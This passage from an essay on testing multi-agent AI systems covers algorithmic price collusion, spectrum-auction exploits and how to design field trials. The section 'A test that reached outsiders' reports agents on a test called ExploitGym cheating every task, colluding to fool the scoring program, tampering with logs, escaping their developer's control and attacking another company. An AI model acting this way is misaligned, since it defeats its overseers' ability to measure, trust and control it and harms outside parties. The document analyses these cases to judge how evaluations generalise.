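| Melting Pot | Partners | The reward for each event in the game |
| Concordia contest | Partners and settings | Which strategies count as cooperative, and how to score them |
| Terrarium | Private information and attacks | A joint utility function |
| Colosseum | Private channels, hidden aims, persuasion | A joint utility function, divided into a share for each agent |

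All four therefore rely on the assumption about utilities to relax the one about the test domain. That is reasonable, because a test needs some standard of success, but it means that none of the four can show whether the standard matches what people would want from the agents.

### Prices in a simulator and at the pump

Pricing software allows a more direct comparison, because economists have studied it both in simulations and in a real market. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs set prices against each other over and over. The programs could see past prices but could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. To measure how far they escaped competition, the researchers used

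Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit once the programs have settled, π_N the profit in the one-round equilibrium, and π_M the profit if the firms priced as a monopoly. In the main two-firm experiments, Δ was roughly 70% to 90%. If competition would earn each firm 20 and monopoly pricing 30, that means a profit of 27 to 29.

The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, its rival cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices back to the old level.

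Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing, such as more frequent adjustments and faster responses to rivals. Margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at stations with a local monopoly. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

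This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had merely predicted demand better, a monopolist or a lone adopter should have gained too. The field study therefore supports the simulation's main prediction, that rival sellers' pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level without anyone agreeing to it.

The German evidence gives much less support to the details of Calvano's simulation. Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take more than 230 years for a station that changed its price ten times a day. The German software must have reached high prices some other way, perhaps by training on old data or following rules that its makers wrote. Two stations may also have bought the same product, in which case their supplier did part of the coordinating. The value of Δ in the simulation also doesn't predict how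 much a German driver will overpay.

### The spectrum auctions

In the 1990s, the US government began selling radio licences through auctions that game theorists had helped to design. Many people count these auctions among game theory's great successes. Stone also saw a failure, because the designers had to simplify the situation and bidders repeatedly exploited what the simplification left out.

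One such exploit is demand reduction. Suppose two firms compete for two identical licences, and each firm values its first licence at $10 million and its second at $8 million. The price rises until the firms want only two licences between them. If both bid honestly, each asks for two until the price reaches $8 million, then settles for one and gains $2 million. If each asks for only one from the start, the auction ends at the opening price of, say, $1 million. Each firm then gains $9 million, and the government collects $2 million instead of $16 million. Neither firm benefits from asking for a second licence, since it would have to push the price to $10 million to get it. The single-item proof for second-price auctions does not apply here, just as it does not apply to search advertising.

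Bidders also used bids to send messages, which a model that treats a bid only as an offer to pay cannot represent. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes how US West was competing with a rival, McLeod, for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West suddenly bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. Most bids were in round thousands, so the last three digits were easy to read as a threat, and McLeod stopped competing for the Rochester licence.

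The spectrum auctions are strong evidence that a guarantee can fail when real participants have options that the model lacks. They are weaker evidence against assuming rational agents, because the firms pursued profit much as the theory predicts, and economists could explain both tricks once they added the missing options. The bidders were also people with time and a great deal of money at stake, so the auctions don't settle whether software agents would find such gaps as readily.

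### A test that reached outsiders

An incident in July 2026 suggests that results from test domains can hold in deployment. It involved about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes on a test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what outside investigators found. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program, and even tried to tamper with logs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that agents also escaped OpenAI's control and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

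All the agents belonged to one company, so the incident can't show how agents with different owners treat one another. It does weaken the argument that test domains are useful because they don't harm outsiders, which holds only if the agents stay inside. It also contradicts the assumption that the designer determines N, the list of agents in a game, because agents in separate sandboxes had become a multi-agent system that their owner never planned. Scoring each agent alone would not have measured that system.

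### What would count as a convincing test

A company that wants to know whether its results from simulated calendars apply to real offices should first publish a prediction. For example, it could predict that assistant A will arrange 90% of meetings successfully and assistant B 80%, and explain the difference. Without such a prediction, almost any outcome in the offices could be interpreted as confirming the results.

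The assistants could then run alongside people, proposing actions without the power to carry them out. According to Stone and Veloso, the air-traffic system OASIS ran at Sydney airport in the 1990s in parallel with human controllers, who kept full control. A trial like this reveals mistakes that the simulator missed, such as an assistant misreading a real calendar. But it can't show how other agents would adapt, because they have no reason to react to proposals that nobody carries out.

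That requires a live trial. The company should assign whole offices at random and vary the share of people in each office who have an assistant. The more obvious design, which gives assistants to randomly chosen individuals and compares them with everyone else, could miss an effect that depends on several people having one. Among the German petrol stations with one nearby rival, for example, margins rose only where both stations had adopted the software.

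To distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one by the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 200 independent meetings for each assistant. Meetings in the same office are not independent, since they involve the same people and rooms, so the trial must be larger. With 20 meetings per office and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 580 meetings in 29 offices for each assistant.

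Some of the other parties should use agents that the company didn't build and has never tested against. The people involved should judge the results, for instance by whether they kept the meeting or moved it afterwards, because the simulator's own scoring rule is also being tested. The company should also record what happens to people who have no assistant. Leibo and colleagues suggest a similar check for Melting Pot, measuring whether the background agents become worse off when the new ones arrive.

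Finally, the company should test its explanation as well as its numbers. If it believes that A does better because A asks about travel time, it can switch that question off in some offices and see whether the advantage disappears. If the advantage remains, the simulator's prediction may have been right for the wrong reason, and the company would have little basis for trusting the next one.
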